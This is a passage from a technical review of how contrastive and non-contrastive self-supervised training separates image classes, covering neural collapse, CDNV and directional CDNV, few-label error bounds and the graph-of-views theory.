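The appendix to Ben-Shaul and colleagues' paper repeats several of these measurements with SimCLR. On CIFAR-100, linear accuracy for both classes and superclasses changed similarly across layers and epochs with SimCLR and VICReg, though it was consistently somewhat higher with VICReg. The random-target control also gave similar results. The appendix reports nearest-centre accuracy for two SimCLR experiments. In one, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet improved greatly on both nearest-centre and linear accuracy over 200 epochs. In the other, a small vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet also improved, but its best layer ended at about 13% nearest-centre accuracy, compared with about 20%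 for VICReg.

Training with SimCLR, a contrastive method, therefore raises nearest-centre accuracy, and its features separate real classes better than random targets. The appendix does not use SimCLR to repeat the comparison of grouping by image and by class, the measurements of class means and spread, or the comparison with a supervised network, so the paper shows those findings only for VICReg.

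The best figures for final accuracy under a contrastive loss come from the 2025 paper by Luthra and colleagues. They trained a double-width ResNet-50 with SimCLR, using the version of the loss that leaves the positive out of the denominator. They built both classifiers from 100 labelled images per class and scored them on test images.

| Dataset | Nearest-centre accuracy (%) | Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Ratio |
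|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 0.93 |
| mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 69.0 | 72.9 | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-100 the ratio is 0.93, well above VICReg's 0.75. The contrastive loss can't be credited with the difference, because the encoder was much larger and the limit of 100 images per class probably held back the probe more than the nearest-centre rule, which has far fewer parameters to fit. Still, in these networks a classifier that uses only class averages comes within five points of a fitted linear one on all three datasets. Contrastive training can evidently produce classes that lie around distinct centres, which a probe score alone would not establish.

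### Does the regularisation term cause the grouping?

VICReg's loss has an invariance term, which measures the squared distance between two views of an image, and a regularisation term, made up of the two penalties against collapse. Ben-Shaul and colleagues plotted both terms during training alongside linear accuracy for the classes. The invariance term improved little, while the regularisation term kept falling and accuracy kept rising. They conclude that regularisation plays a key role in grouping images by class, and their abstract makes the stronger claim that it drives the process.

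The curves are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, including the number of epochs. A term can also keep affecting training while its curve is flat. Regularisation spreads the outputs out and invariance holds views of the same image together, so the invariance term can stay level because it counteracts regularisation at every step. The invariance term also measures absolute distance, so if the outputs spread out while the distance between views stays the same, the views have become closer relative to everything else.

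Another reason to doubt that regularisation could do this alone is that VICReg computes its two penalties from the whole batch of outputs, without regard to which output belongs to which image. The penalties stay the same if we shuffle the outputs among the images, just as InfoNCE does when a cat and a truck trade places, so they can't favour an arrangement in which cats lie near other cats. In SimCLR, the push away from negatives is the counterpart of regularisation.

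Ben-Shaul and colleagues also varied the regularisation directly, training VICReg with three different weights on the penalty for low variance and keeping the other loss weights fixed.

| Weight on the variance penalty | Linear accuracy for classes |
|---|---|
| 5 | Significantly lower than the default |
| 25 (default) | Default |
| 100 | Comparable to the default, despite a much higher invariance loss |

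This is better evidence than the curves because Ben-Shaul and colleagues changed the regularisation weight and observed the effect. The results indicate that VICReg needs enough regularisation to learn class information, and that it can still learn it with looser agreement between views. But quadrupling the default weight brought no clear gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regularisation drives the grouping. A simpler explanation is that too little regularisation leaves the features partly collapsed, and that more does not help once they are spread out. Ben-Shaul and colleagues say that how the regularisation term would group images by class "remains unclear".

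A sharper test would switch off one term partway through training, after the views have come together, and see whether class accuracy kept rising. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) runs a similar kind of test on DINO, removing components of its training one at a time to find which one makes features match corresponding parts of objects. With only two large crops per image, the part-matching score was 31.2, and adding eight small crops raised it only to 32.0, so the small crops are not the source of that ability. The study measures part matching rather than class separation, but the same method would work for class separation.

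Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, controlled which objects appeared together during pretraining and found that learning these co-occurrences can make category-level features emerge significantly faster. This suggests that regularities in the images are one cause of the grouping, whatever the loss function.

### Why the later phase is slow

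A theory of how self-supervised networks learn offers a possible link between falling regularisation and rising class accuracy. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, analysed Barlow Twins, a method without negatives that asks each output coordinate to agree across two views and different coordinates to be uncorrelated. For a linear network they solved the training process exactly. If the weights start small, all outputs begin close to a single point. They then spread out along one direction, later along a second, and so on. Direction $j$ appears at about the time

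$$\tau_j=\frac{-\log\big(s_j^2(0)\,\gamma_j\big)}{8\gamma_j}$$

Here $s_j(0)$ is the direction's initial size, and $\gamma_j$ measures how much variation along it the two views share. The time a direction takes to appear depends mostly on $\gamma_j$. If $s_j^2(0)$ is one millionth, a direction with $\gamma_j=0.1$ takes about twelve times as long as one with $\gamma_j=1$.

Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50s on STL-10 with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, and saw the same steps in all three. The steps were clearest with small starting weights and a low learning rate, but still appeared, less clearly, under normal settings. The researchers did not immediately see the steps with BYOL.

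Each new direction makes the outputs more varied, which lowers VICReg's regularisation penalty even if the distance between views stays the same. If the directions that appear late distinguish classes, class accuracy will rise as the penalty falls, as Ben-Shaul and colleagues observed. On this explanation, the regularisation term encourages new directions, while the images and their alterations determine what those directions represent. The same explanation would also apply to SimCLR.

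This account lacks evidence that the late directions distinguish classes. Simon and colleagues left the connection with classification accuracy to future work. Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a blog post by the same researchers, mentions that the earliest directions sometimes encode the hue and saturation of an image's average colour. It also lists as an open question whether early directions are more useful than late ones.

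## Spread within classes and spread along the line between them

Two encoders can have the same nearest-centre accuracy even if one packs each class into a tight ball and the other scatters it widely. Researchers therefore also compare the spread within classes with the distance between them. Contrastive features often look poor by this measure, even when a linear probe on them is accurate. The direction of the spread explains the mismatch, because spread along the line joining two class means does much more harm than spread at right angles to it.

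### Neural collapse

Supervised training tends to make classes extremely compact. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and continued training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. They saw four changes, which they together named neural collapse. The last-layer features of images in the same class moved together until almost no spread remained. The class means, measured from the average of all images, became equal in length and formed equal angles with each other. The final layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean. Finally, the network's decisions came to match the nearest-centre rule.

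With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share. Two means end up pointing in opposite directions, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and ten at about 96 degrees to each other. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

These measurements come from training images, which a large network can fit almost perfectly. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) proved in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that classes that collapse in training should also be compact on new images, given enough training images per class. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), reports that during supervised training, the spread within classes relative to the distance between them fell on both training and test images. Classes the network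 had never seen also became more compact when the training set contained more classes.

A contrastive loss pushes images of different cats apart, even though they belong to the same class. We should therefore not expect contrastive pretraining to produce neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to a single point. It is more useful to measure how far the features are from collapse.

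### CDNV and directional CDNV

To measure that distance from collapse, Galanti and colleagues introduced the class-distance normalised variance, or CDNV. For two classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it is

$$V=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}$$

Here $v_1$ is the average squared distance from the first class's features to their mean, and $v_2$ is the same for the second class. Each equals the class's variance summed over all coordinates. CDNV is zero when each class's features are all at a single point. It is 1 when images typically lie as far from their own class's centre as the two centres lie from each other. Doubling the length of every feature vector doesn't change CDNV, because the numerator and denominator both grow fourfold. With more than two classes, researchers average it over all pairs of classes.

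The 2026 paper by Luthra and colleagues omits the 2 in the denominator of the formula above, so its CDNV values are twice as large. Their 2025 paper divides one class's variance by the squared distance, which gives the same average as the formula above when every pair is counted in both orders. All CDNV values and formulas below use the form with the 2.

The 2025 paper by Luthra and colleagues also introduced directional CDNV. It keeps the same denominator but counts only the variance along the line that joins the two means:

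$$\tilde V=\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}$$

The quantity $s_1^2$ is the variance of the first class's features after they are projected onto that line. Directional CDNV never exceeds CDNV, and dividing it by CDNV gives the share of the spread that lies along the line. If classes spread equally in each of 100 dimensions, directional CDNV is a hundredth of CDNV.

CDNV and directional CDNV can differ greatly. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs differ by 2 in one coordinate and vary from −100 to 100 in the other, CDNV is about 833 and directional CDNV is zero.

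A low directional CDNV is still a stricter requirement than linear separability, so a linear probe can succeed even when the value is high. In the earlier example of two parallel lines that overlap only partly, the classes are linearly separable, but directional CDNV is about 0.33 because the line joining the means runs almost lengthwise through both classes. Shrinking the horizontal axis a hundredfold lowers it to about 0.00003. A low value guarantees that a simple classifier will work if it is given the class centres.

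### The "crowding problem"

Song, Qiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Discriminability of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, argue that self-supervised features have a "crowding problem", in which classes spread so widely that they overlap at their edges. They trained encoders on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs with five self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL, Barlow Twins, SwAV and MAE) and with labels. SwAV sorts images into clusters during training and encourages two views of an image to fall into the same cluster. The MAE encoder was a vision transformer and the rest were ResNet-50s. In a two-dimensional plot of eight random classes, the supervised classes formed separate groups, the classes from MAE formed no clear groups, and those from the other four methods formed overlapping groups.

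They also measured the average distance between class means and the average variance within classes.

| Method | Distance between class means | Variance within classes | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 1.17 | 1.15 | 70.15 |
| BYOL | 0.90 | 0.65 | 71.48 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.06 | 1.11 | 73.97 |
| SwAV | 1.12 | 1.01 | 75.78 |
| MAE | 0.14 | 0.85 | 66.85 |
| Supervised | 1.32 | 0.62 | 79.24 |

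Dividing the variance by the squared distance doesn't give a valid CDNV for each method, because the two columns can't be on the same scale. Song and colleagues say that they rescaled every feature vector to length 1. The variance within a class plus the squared length of the class mean would then equal 1, so no variance could exceed 1, but the figures for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and SwAV are all above 1.

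The BYOL and supervised rows are also impossible if the features have unit length. In the supervised row, a variance of 0.62 leaves an average squared length of 0.38 for the class means. The average squared distance between a thousand such means is at most about twice 0.38, so their average distance is at most about 0.87, but the table gives 1.32. For BYOL, the limit is 0.84 and the table gives 0.90. Only the MAE row is consistent with unit-length features.

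The paper's formulas suggest why, since they compute the class means from the rescaled features but the variance from how far the original features, which can have any length, lie from those means. An encoder with longer features would then get a larger variance even if its classes were arranged the same way. The variances are therefore poor evidence that BYOL's classes (0.65) are nearly as compact as supervised ones or that SimCLR's (1.15) are the most spread out.

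The distances between class means are more reliable, since their formula uses rescaled features throughout. The means are farthest apart for the supervised model and very close together for MAE. But distance alone doesn't predict accuracy, since SimCLR has the largest distance of the self-supervised methods and the second-lowest probe score.

Song and colleagues also tried to reduce crowding by adding a loss that pulls together images scored as similar and pushes the others apart. It raised SimCLR's probe accuracy from 70.15% to 72.09% and MAE's from 66.85% to 72.76%. These gains are consistent with crowding lowering accuracy, but they could have other causes, because the method also adds a network that scores similarity and a second encoder that guides it.

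The plots and the supervised comparison still make it plausible that self-supervised classes are widely spread. Whether this affects separability depends on the direction of the spread, which neither the plots nor the table shows.

### A worked example in 100 dimensions

Consider two classes in a 100-dimensional space, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their means are 2 apart. Each class has a standard deviation of 0.25 along the line joining the means and 0.5 in each of the other 99 directions.

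The variance of each class is $0.25^2+99\times0.5^2\approx24.8$, so CDNV is $24.8/4\approx6.2$. This is very far from collapse, since a typical image lies about two and a half times as far from its own centre as the centres lie from each other. Directional CDNV is $0.25^2/4\approx0.016$.

If we know the two means exactly, the nearest-centre rule misclassifies an image only when it lies more than 1 (half the distance between the means) from its own class mean in the direction of the other. That is four standard deviations, and about 0.003% of images lie that far out. Displacement in the other 99 directions has no effect because it adds the same amount to the image's squared distance from both means.

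The cancellation fails when we estimate the centres from a few labelled images. With ten labels per class, each estimated centre typically misses the true one by about 1.6 across the 99 irrelevant directions, not much less than the gap of 2. An image displaced in the same direction as the error in the wrong class's centre now looks closer to that class.

We can calculate the effect by subtracting an image's squared distance to the right centre from its squared distance to the wrong one. The rule misclassifies the image when this difference is negative. In this example the difference averages 4, and its variance comes from the image's position along the line and from errors in the centres. If we treat the difference as normally distributed, the error rates are as follows.

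| Labelled images per class | Variance from position along the line | Variance from errors in the centres | Nearest-centre error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75.3 | 32% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 6% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06% |
| Centres known exactly | 1 | 0 | 0.003% |

The classifier is not much better than chance with one label per class and almost perfect with a hundred, although CDNV is 6.2 in both cases.

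The error rate also depends on the number of irrelevant directions. If the same total variance lay in one irrelevant direction instead of 99, CDNV and directional CDNV would be unchanged, but with ten labels per class the rule would misclassify about a third of images instead of 6%. When the spread covers many directions, an image's displacement from its class centre and the error in an estimated centre rarely point the same way, so their effects mostly average out.

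Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, describe a general theory of this effect. It approximates each class as an ellipsoid and gives the error with $m$ labels per class as the tail of a normal distribution beyond a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio rises with the distance between the centres and falls when the spread overlaps with the line between them. It also depends on the effective number of directions, which they calculate from the variances $\lambda_i$ along a class's perpendicular axes:

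$$D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

In the worked example, $D$ is about 99, but it would be about 1 if the irrelevant spread all lay in one direction. When the total spread is fixed, distributing it over more directions reduces errors. Li and colleagues report that the predictions closely matched the errors of a trained ResNet-50 on pairs of new ImageNet categories, with one, two and five labelled images per category.

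Their published formula contains only the dominant terms. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives a fuller version that also accounts for how far the two classes spread in the same directions. The classes in the worked example spread in all the same directions, so the shorter formula would underestimate their error.

### A bound on the error with few labels

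Real features are not Gaussian, so theorists look for limits on the error that hold whatever the shape of the classes. An older limit, from *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, is roughly proportional to CDNV multiplied by $1+1/m$, so more labels barely improve it. In the worked example it is uninformative because it exceeds 100% for any number of labels.

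The 2026 paper by Luthra and colleagues proves a limit in which directional CDNV takes the leading role. For two classes with equal total variance and at least ten labels per class, it says that

$$\text{nearest-centre error}\;\le\;4\tilde V+\big(\sqrt{E_1}+\sqrt{E_2}+\sqrt{E_3}\big)^2$$

where

$$E_1=\frac{16V^2+2V}{m},\qquad E_2=\frac{2V}{m},\qquad E_3=\frac{\Theta+8(m-1)V^2}{m^3}$$

The quantity $\Theta$ grows with the number and size of extreme outliers. The upper bound on the nearest-centre error also applies to the error of the best linear classifier, as any such bound does.

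#### Why the constant is 4

If we know the centres exactly, an image is misclassified only if it strays from its own centre by at least half the distance $d$ between them, measured along the line joining them. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of straying at least $t$ from an average is no more than the variance divided by $t^2$. With $t=d/2$, the chance of a mistake is therefore at most $s^2/(d/2)^2=4s^2/d^2$, which is four times the directional CDNV.

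Cantelli's one-sided inequality lowers the limit slightly, to $4\tilde V/(1+4\tilde V)$. No upper limit based only on the variance can be lower, because some classes reach this one exactly. In a class with the same directional CDNV as the worked example, one image in 17 could sit exactly at the midpoint between the centres, with the other 16 slightly beyond their own centre, on the side away from the other class. If ties count as mistakes, the error is 1/17, or 5.9%. The Gaussian class had the same directional CDNV but an error of 0.003%, so classes with equal values of this measure can have very different error rates.

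When $\tilde V$ is small, $4\tilde V/(1+4\tilde V)$ is almost the same as $4\tilde V$, so no constant below 4 would be valid for every class. The simplest version of the 2025 bound used a constant of 14.

#### Why the CDNV terms fade

All three $E$ terms come from errors in the estimated centres. An average of $m$ images has $1/m$ of the variance of a single image, so $E_1$ and $E_2$ shrink in proportion to $1/m$ and $E_3$ shrinks faster. The spread across the line affects the limit only through these errors. As the number of labels grows, only $4\tilde V$ remains.

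If one class is wider than the other, the full theorem includes a small correction. The wider class's estimated centre has more error, which makes it appear farther away on average, so the rule is slightly biased towards the narrower class. This bias also shrinks as the number of labels grows.

#### How tight the bound is

In the worked example, the limit is very loose. It stays above 50%, the error of a coin toss, until there are about 2,000 labels per class, although ten per class are enough for a true error of 6%. This is partly because the proof must cover cases where all the spread lies in a single direction. In the example, the spread covers 99 directions, which is much more favourable.

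The limit is tighter on real encoders. Luthra and colleagues tested it on publicly available encoders with random pairs of classes from mini-ImageNet, estimating the class centres from varying numbers of labelled images. With moderate numbers of labels, their limit fell below 50% and followed the measured error closely. The 2025 limit stayed above 50% in the same test, though in the 2025 paper it had dropped below 45% at 500 labels per class for SimCLR-style encoders. The new limit contains the term $16V^2/m$, so it can be below 50% at 500 labels only if CDNV is below about 4. These encoders must therefore have had a moderate total spread as well as a small spread along the lines between class centres.

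The limit on error is much weaker with many classes, because the proof adds up the possible errors against every other class. If directional CDNV is 1/32 for every pair, the leading term is 12.5% for two classes and more than 1,200% for a hundred. The limit can't explain high accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes.

### What training changes

The main evidence about contrastive training comes from the 2025 paper by Luthra and colleagues. They trained SimCLR for 2,000 epochs and measured both ratios on training and test images. CDNV fell only modestly, while directional CDNV fell about tenfold. For comparison, they trained the same network with the negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL), which uses labels to exclude images of the anchor's class from its negatives, and both ratios fell substantially.

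They repeated the experiment with MoCo v2, an updated version of MoCo, and again found that directional CDNV fell tenfold with both losses. CDNV ended much lower with NSCL. On CIFAR-10, NSCL also lowered directional CDNV by a further factor of ten, so labels reduced spread along the lines between classes as well as across them.

The 2026 paper shows that the pattern also occurs with non-contrastive training. Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR, VICReg, MAE and DINOv2 from scratch on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. DINOv2 is a successor to DINO that also learns to predict features of hidden patches. Directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to roughly 0.03–0.125. CDNV fell only modestly, and in some runs it rose for a while. The results were similar on training and test images.

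The next table converts directional CDNV into the nearest-centre error for two classes whose centres are known exactly, to show what such a fall means.

| Directional CDNV | Error if the classes are Gaussian | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 67% |
| 0.125 | 8% | 33% |
| 0.031 | 0.2% | 11% |

For Gaussian classes, training would therefore reduce the error from 24–36% to 0.2–8%. The errors for real classes probably lie between the values in the two columns.

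Directional CDNV fell much further than CDNV, so a smaller share of each class's spread must have lain along the lines joining the class means by the end. Greater distance between the means could not alone explain this, because the two measures have the same denominator and would have fallen by the same factor. Ben-Shaul and colleagues found that the gains in VICReg came from class means moving apart while the spread within classes, relative to random groups, stayed roughly constant. The two results are compatible, because the total spread can stay the same while its direction changes.

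Luthra and colleagues checked this more directly by splitting the variance within classes into a part along the line between classes and a part perpendicular to it. For all the methods they tested, the part along the line fell rapidly during training, while the perpendicular part stayed large.

The small directional CDNV only partly explains why self-supervised features need few labels. When the centres are known, nearest-centre error depends only on how classes spread along the lines joining their centres, so a low directional CDNV comes close to restating that the classes are easy to tell apart. The bound also shows how spread in other directions matters when labels are scarce, but it doesn't explain why training without labels reduces the spread along the joining lines.

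### Several labellings at once

An image belongs to many classes, since the same photograph can show a dog, an animal, something brown and something outdoors. Contrastive training receives none of these labels, so the features could suit several of them at once. In the mini-ImageNet experiments, directional CDNV fell much more than CDNV, both for the 100 original classes and for ten broader groups, such as birds and marine life. Luthra and colleagues formed the broader groups with the language model GPT-4o.

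They also proved that if directional CDNV is small for two independent labellings, the lines joining their class means must be nearly perpendicular. Suppose every image shows a red or blue circle or square, with all four combinations equally common. The shape axis runs from the mean of the circles to the mean of the squares, and the colour axis from the mean of the red images to the mean of the blue ones. Let the two means in each pair be a distance $d$ apart, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the axes.

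Going from red to blue then moves the features by $cd$ along the shape axis, averaged over the two shapes. Half of the circles are red and half are blue, and the same is true of the squares. The colour difference therefore spreads each shape along the shape axis, adding an average variance of at least $(cd)^2/4$. Dividing by $d^2$ shows that directional CDNV for shape is at least $c^2/4$. Turning this around gives

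$$|c|\le2\sqrt{\tilde V}$$

If directional CDNV is 1/32, the cosine is at most 0.35, so the angle is at least 69 degrees. At 1/64, the angle is at least 75 degrees. An encoder can't separate both shape and colour well along the same line, because differences in colour would spread out each shape class along that line, and differences in shape would spread out each colour class.

The general theorem allows more classes and unequal distances. If the other labelling has $K$ classes and the distances are equal, the cosine is at most $\sqrt{2K\tilde V}$. This bound weakens quickly as $K$ grows. With a directional CDNV of 1/32 and 16 classes in each labelling, it reaches 1, which is true of any cosine. The theorem also requires the labellings to be independent, so it doesn't apply to a class and the broader group that contains it, such as dogs and animals.

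Luthra and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic 64-by-64-pixel images that varied independently in shape, size, colour and background style. They trained a ResNet-18 on them without labels and measured the cosines between axes from different labellings. Before training, the axes overlapped substantially. During training, the median cosine, ignoring sign, fell quickly and settled near zero, below the theorem's limit.

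Training changed the arrangement of the axes, which overlapped substantially at the start and ended nearly perpendicular. Their final angles alone would be unremarkable, because two random directions in the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18's features typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. However, the properties were independent by design, while those of real photographs are often correlated. For example, boats usually appear with water.

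Nissani (2023) also tested many labellings in *Contrastive Learning and the Emergence of Attributes Associations*. He trained small networks on handwritten digits with a contrastive loss, using slightly distorted copies as views, then fitted linear classifiers to all 1,024 possible two-way groupings of the ten digits. One grouping, for example, separates 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9, which contain a long, nearly vertical stroke, from the rest. He counted how often a two-way classification had a lower error than the ten-way classification of digits from the same features.

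| Groupings with a lower error than full classification (%) | Contrastive | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits, all 1,024 groupings | 93 | 23 |
| 47 digits and letters, 1,000 random groupings | 98 | 32 |

Nissani concludes that contrastive features carry information about attributes, such as strokes, that supervised features lack. But each network's threshold was its own ten-way error on the digits, 1.4% for the contrastive network and 0.9% for the supervised one, which weakens the comparison. A grouping with a 1.2% error would count as a success for the contrastive network and a failure for the supervised one. The groupings also depend only on which digit an image shows, so they can't show whether the features record anything that varies among images of the same digit, such as slant or stroke thickness. Finding such information would be stronger evidence for separation under independent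 labellings.

### How crowded classes can have good probes

Recording many properties at once makes classes wide. Suppose an encoder records 26 independent yes-or-no properties, each along its own perpendicular axis, with the same gap between "yes" and "no" and no other variation. A linear probe could read every property perfectly, and directional CDNV would be zero for each. But within either class of any one property, the other 25 still vary, and each adds a quarter of the squared gap to the variance. CDNV is therefore $25/4$, or about 6.2, as in the 100-dimensional example. Luthra and colleagues generalize this construction so that CDNV can be arbitrarily large while directional CDNV stays small for every property.

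An encoder that reached neural collapse for one of these properties would have to erase the other 25. Some of the "crowding" that Song and colleagues describe may therefore be information about other properties of the images, which supervised training encourages a network to discard. A linear probe can ignore this information by giving no weight to the directions that encode it. But distances between neighbouring images reflect every property, so the information affects both a two-dimensional plot that tries to preserve those distances and a vote among nearest neighbours. This helps to explain how two encoders can tie on a linear probe and differ on the vote.

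Some crowding still does harm. SimCLR's probe score in Song and colleagues' table is nine points below the supervised one, so the features of some ImageNet classes probably overlap so that no flat boundary can fully separate them. Spread away from the line between classes also hurts accuracy when labels are scarce. ImageNet has about 1,300 labelled images per class, enough to estimate each centre well despite this spread. With only one labelled image per class, the situation would be like the first row of the worked example, where the same kind of spread raised the error from 0.003% to 32%.

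## Why training on single images could separate classes

The contrastive loss contains no class labels, yet training with it narrows classes along the lines that join their centres. The usual explanation is an argument in four steps:

1. Training pulls views of the same image together.
2. Two images of the same class produce similar views more often than two images of different classes do.
3. Similar views get similar features, so the pull passes from image to image along chains of similar views, and most of these chains stay within a class.
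4. The encoder cannot break the chains without noticeably raising the loss.

The first step follows from the loss if training succeeds. Most of the disagreement is about how often images share views and how much breaking a chain raises the loss, both of which depend on the images and the network.

### Why the loss alone is not enough

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the contrastive loss in terms of two properties. Alignment is the closeness of the two outputs for a positive pair. Uniformity is how evenly the outputs for all views spread over the sphere of vectors of length 1. They measure them as

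$$L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{-2\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for a view $x$, $x^+$ is its positive, and $x'$ is an independently chosen view. Lower values are better for both measures. Wang and Isola prove that the contrastive loss optimises both properties as the number of negatives approaches infinity. They also found that, on standard image and text datasets, the two measures agreed strongly with performance on later tasks, and training on them directly worked at least as well as contrastive training.

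Neither alignment nor even spread depends on classes. Suppose the outputs lie on a circle and there are four images, two of cats and two of dogs. With perfect alignment, all views of an image share one point, and the most even spread puts the four points at the corners of a square. The six ways to choose two corners for the cats all have the same loss. In four of them, the cats are on neighbouring corners, so a straight line can separate them from the dogs. In the other two, the cats are on opposite corners, and no straight line can separate the classes. The nearest-centre rule also fails in those two cases, because both class averages lie at the centre of the square.

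Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. They consider an encoder that assigns a random point on the sphere to each of a large number of images from K classes, and maps all views of an image to its point. Alignment and uniformity are both as good as possible, but classification accuracy is barely above 1/K, the level of guessing. Since a low loss doesn't ensure accuracy, the agreement that Wang and Isola observed must depend on which encoders training tends to produce.

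One more dimension would remove the problem, because a plane can split the four corners of a tetrahedron in every possible way. Dubois and colleagues use a similar example with cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. More generally, they group inputs that the alterations make interchangeable, and consider tasks that give every input in a group the same label. They prove that a linear probe can solve all such tasks only if the number of feature dimensions is at least the number of groups minus one. If no two images shared a view, each image would be its own group, and features for ImageNet's training set would need about 1.28 million dimensions instead of 2,048.

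Extra dimensions would still not explain why a few labels are enough. For the best possible encoder, Dubois and colleagues give the worst-case expected error with $n$ labels and $G$ groups as $(1-1/G)^n$. With 50 labels, the error is 0.5% for ten groups but almost 100% for 1.28 million, because almost none of the groups would have a label. So something must make different images of cats at least partly interchangeable.

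### What one shared view changes

Now suppose half of each cat's views are the same close-up of grey fur, which could come from either photograph. The encoder receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. Suppose also that it maps each cat's remaining views to that cat's own corner.

If the cats are on neighbouring corners, the encoder can put the close-up midway between them, at a squared distance of 0.59 from each. If they are on opposite corners, the average squared distance to the two cats is 2, wherever on the circle the close-up goes. With a temperature of 0.5, very many negatives and the close-up in the best position for each arrangement, the contrastive loss is about 0.38 lower for neighbouring corners. Minimising the loss now leads to the arrangement that a line can separate, although the loss still uses no labels. The difference in loss shrinks as the shared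 view becomes rarer, and disappears if the cats never share one.

### Views that are independent given the class

The earliest of the main proofs makes a much stronger assumption than one shared view. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* treats a positive pair as two samples from the same "latent class", a hidden category that the training data does not name. If the two samples are independent given the class, the positive for a view of the tabby could be any view of any cat. Its average output is then the class mean $\mu_y$, so

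$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot\mu_y\big]$$

Pulling positives together is then the same, on average, as pulling every view towards the centre of its class, so no chains are needed. The paper uses this framework to guarantee average performance on classification tasks made up of latent classes.

That guarantee became weaker as the number of negatives grew, because more of them came from the anchor's own class. In practice, more negatives often help. Zhang and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating the negatives as a random sample from which the loss estimates all the class centres, so that even negatives from the anchor's own class contribute. They compare the contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ with $L_{\text{sup}}$, the cross-entropy of a classifier that uses the class means as its weights. After rescaling both so that the numbers of negatives and classes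 don't matter, they prove that

$$L_{\text{con}}-\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}-\frac{e}{\sqrt M}\;\le\; L_{\text{sup}}\;\le\; L_{\text{con}}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}$$

where $M$ is the number of negatives and Var is the variance of the outputs within classes. With 510 negatives, $e/\sqrt M$ is about 0.12.

The weak point is the independence assumption. Two crops of one photograph share the tabby's markings, the lighting and the background, so they resemble each other far more than crops of two different cats do. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the latent classes finer than the labels, for example a specific type of car instead of all cars. In the extreme case, each image is its own latent class. The assumption is then plausible, but a guarantee about such classes concerns telling images apart, and doesn't explain why two cats should end up together. (Luthra and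 colleagues later bounded the gap between the contrastive loss and its supervised counterpart, NSCL, without assuming independence.)

### The graph of views

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021), replaced independence with a condition on how views connect. They treat every possible view as a node in a graph and link two views if the same image could produce both. The weight of the link is the probability of drawing the two views as a positive pair:

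$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[A(x\mid\bar x)\,A(x'\mid\bar x)\big]$$

Here $A(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that altering the image $\bar x$ gives the view $x$. Views of two different cats may be linked only through a chain of other views.

They also introduced a loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^2\big]$$

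The first term falls when positive pairs have similar outputs, and the second rises when independent views do. Minimising this loss amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised matrix of edge weights. Spectral clustering, a standard way to split a graph into parts with weak connections between them, uses the same eigenvectors. In HaoChen and colleagues' experiments, the loss performed about as well as SimCLR's and did not need large batches.

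In the four-image example, the close-up connects the two cats, so the graph has three separate parts: the cats, one dog and the other dog. The matrix has three eigenvalues of 1, one for each part. An encoder with three outputs that minimises the loss maps all the cat views to one point and each dog's views to a point of their own. The next eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector distinguishes one cat from the other. An encoder with a fourth output would therefore also separate the cats, but less strongly.

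The theorem for real data has three main assumptions. A classifier must be able to recover the class from a single view with error at most $\alpha$, so links between classes are rare. The network must be able to represent a minimiser of the loss. And the graph must not fall into too many weakly connected parts. To measure this, consider dividing the graph into $m$ parts and finding the part with the largest share of its link weight leading outside. The quantity $\rho_m$ is the smallest that this largest share can be, over all possible divisions. If the encoder has $k$ outputs, at least twice the number of classes, then

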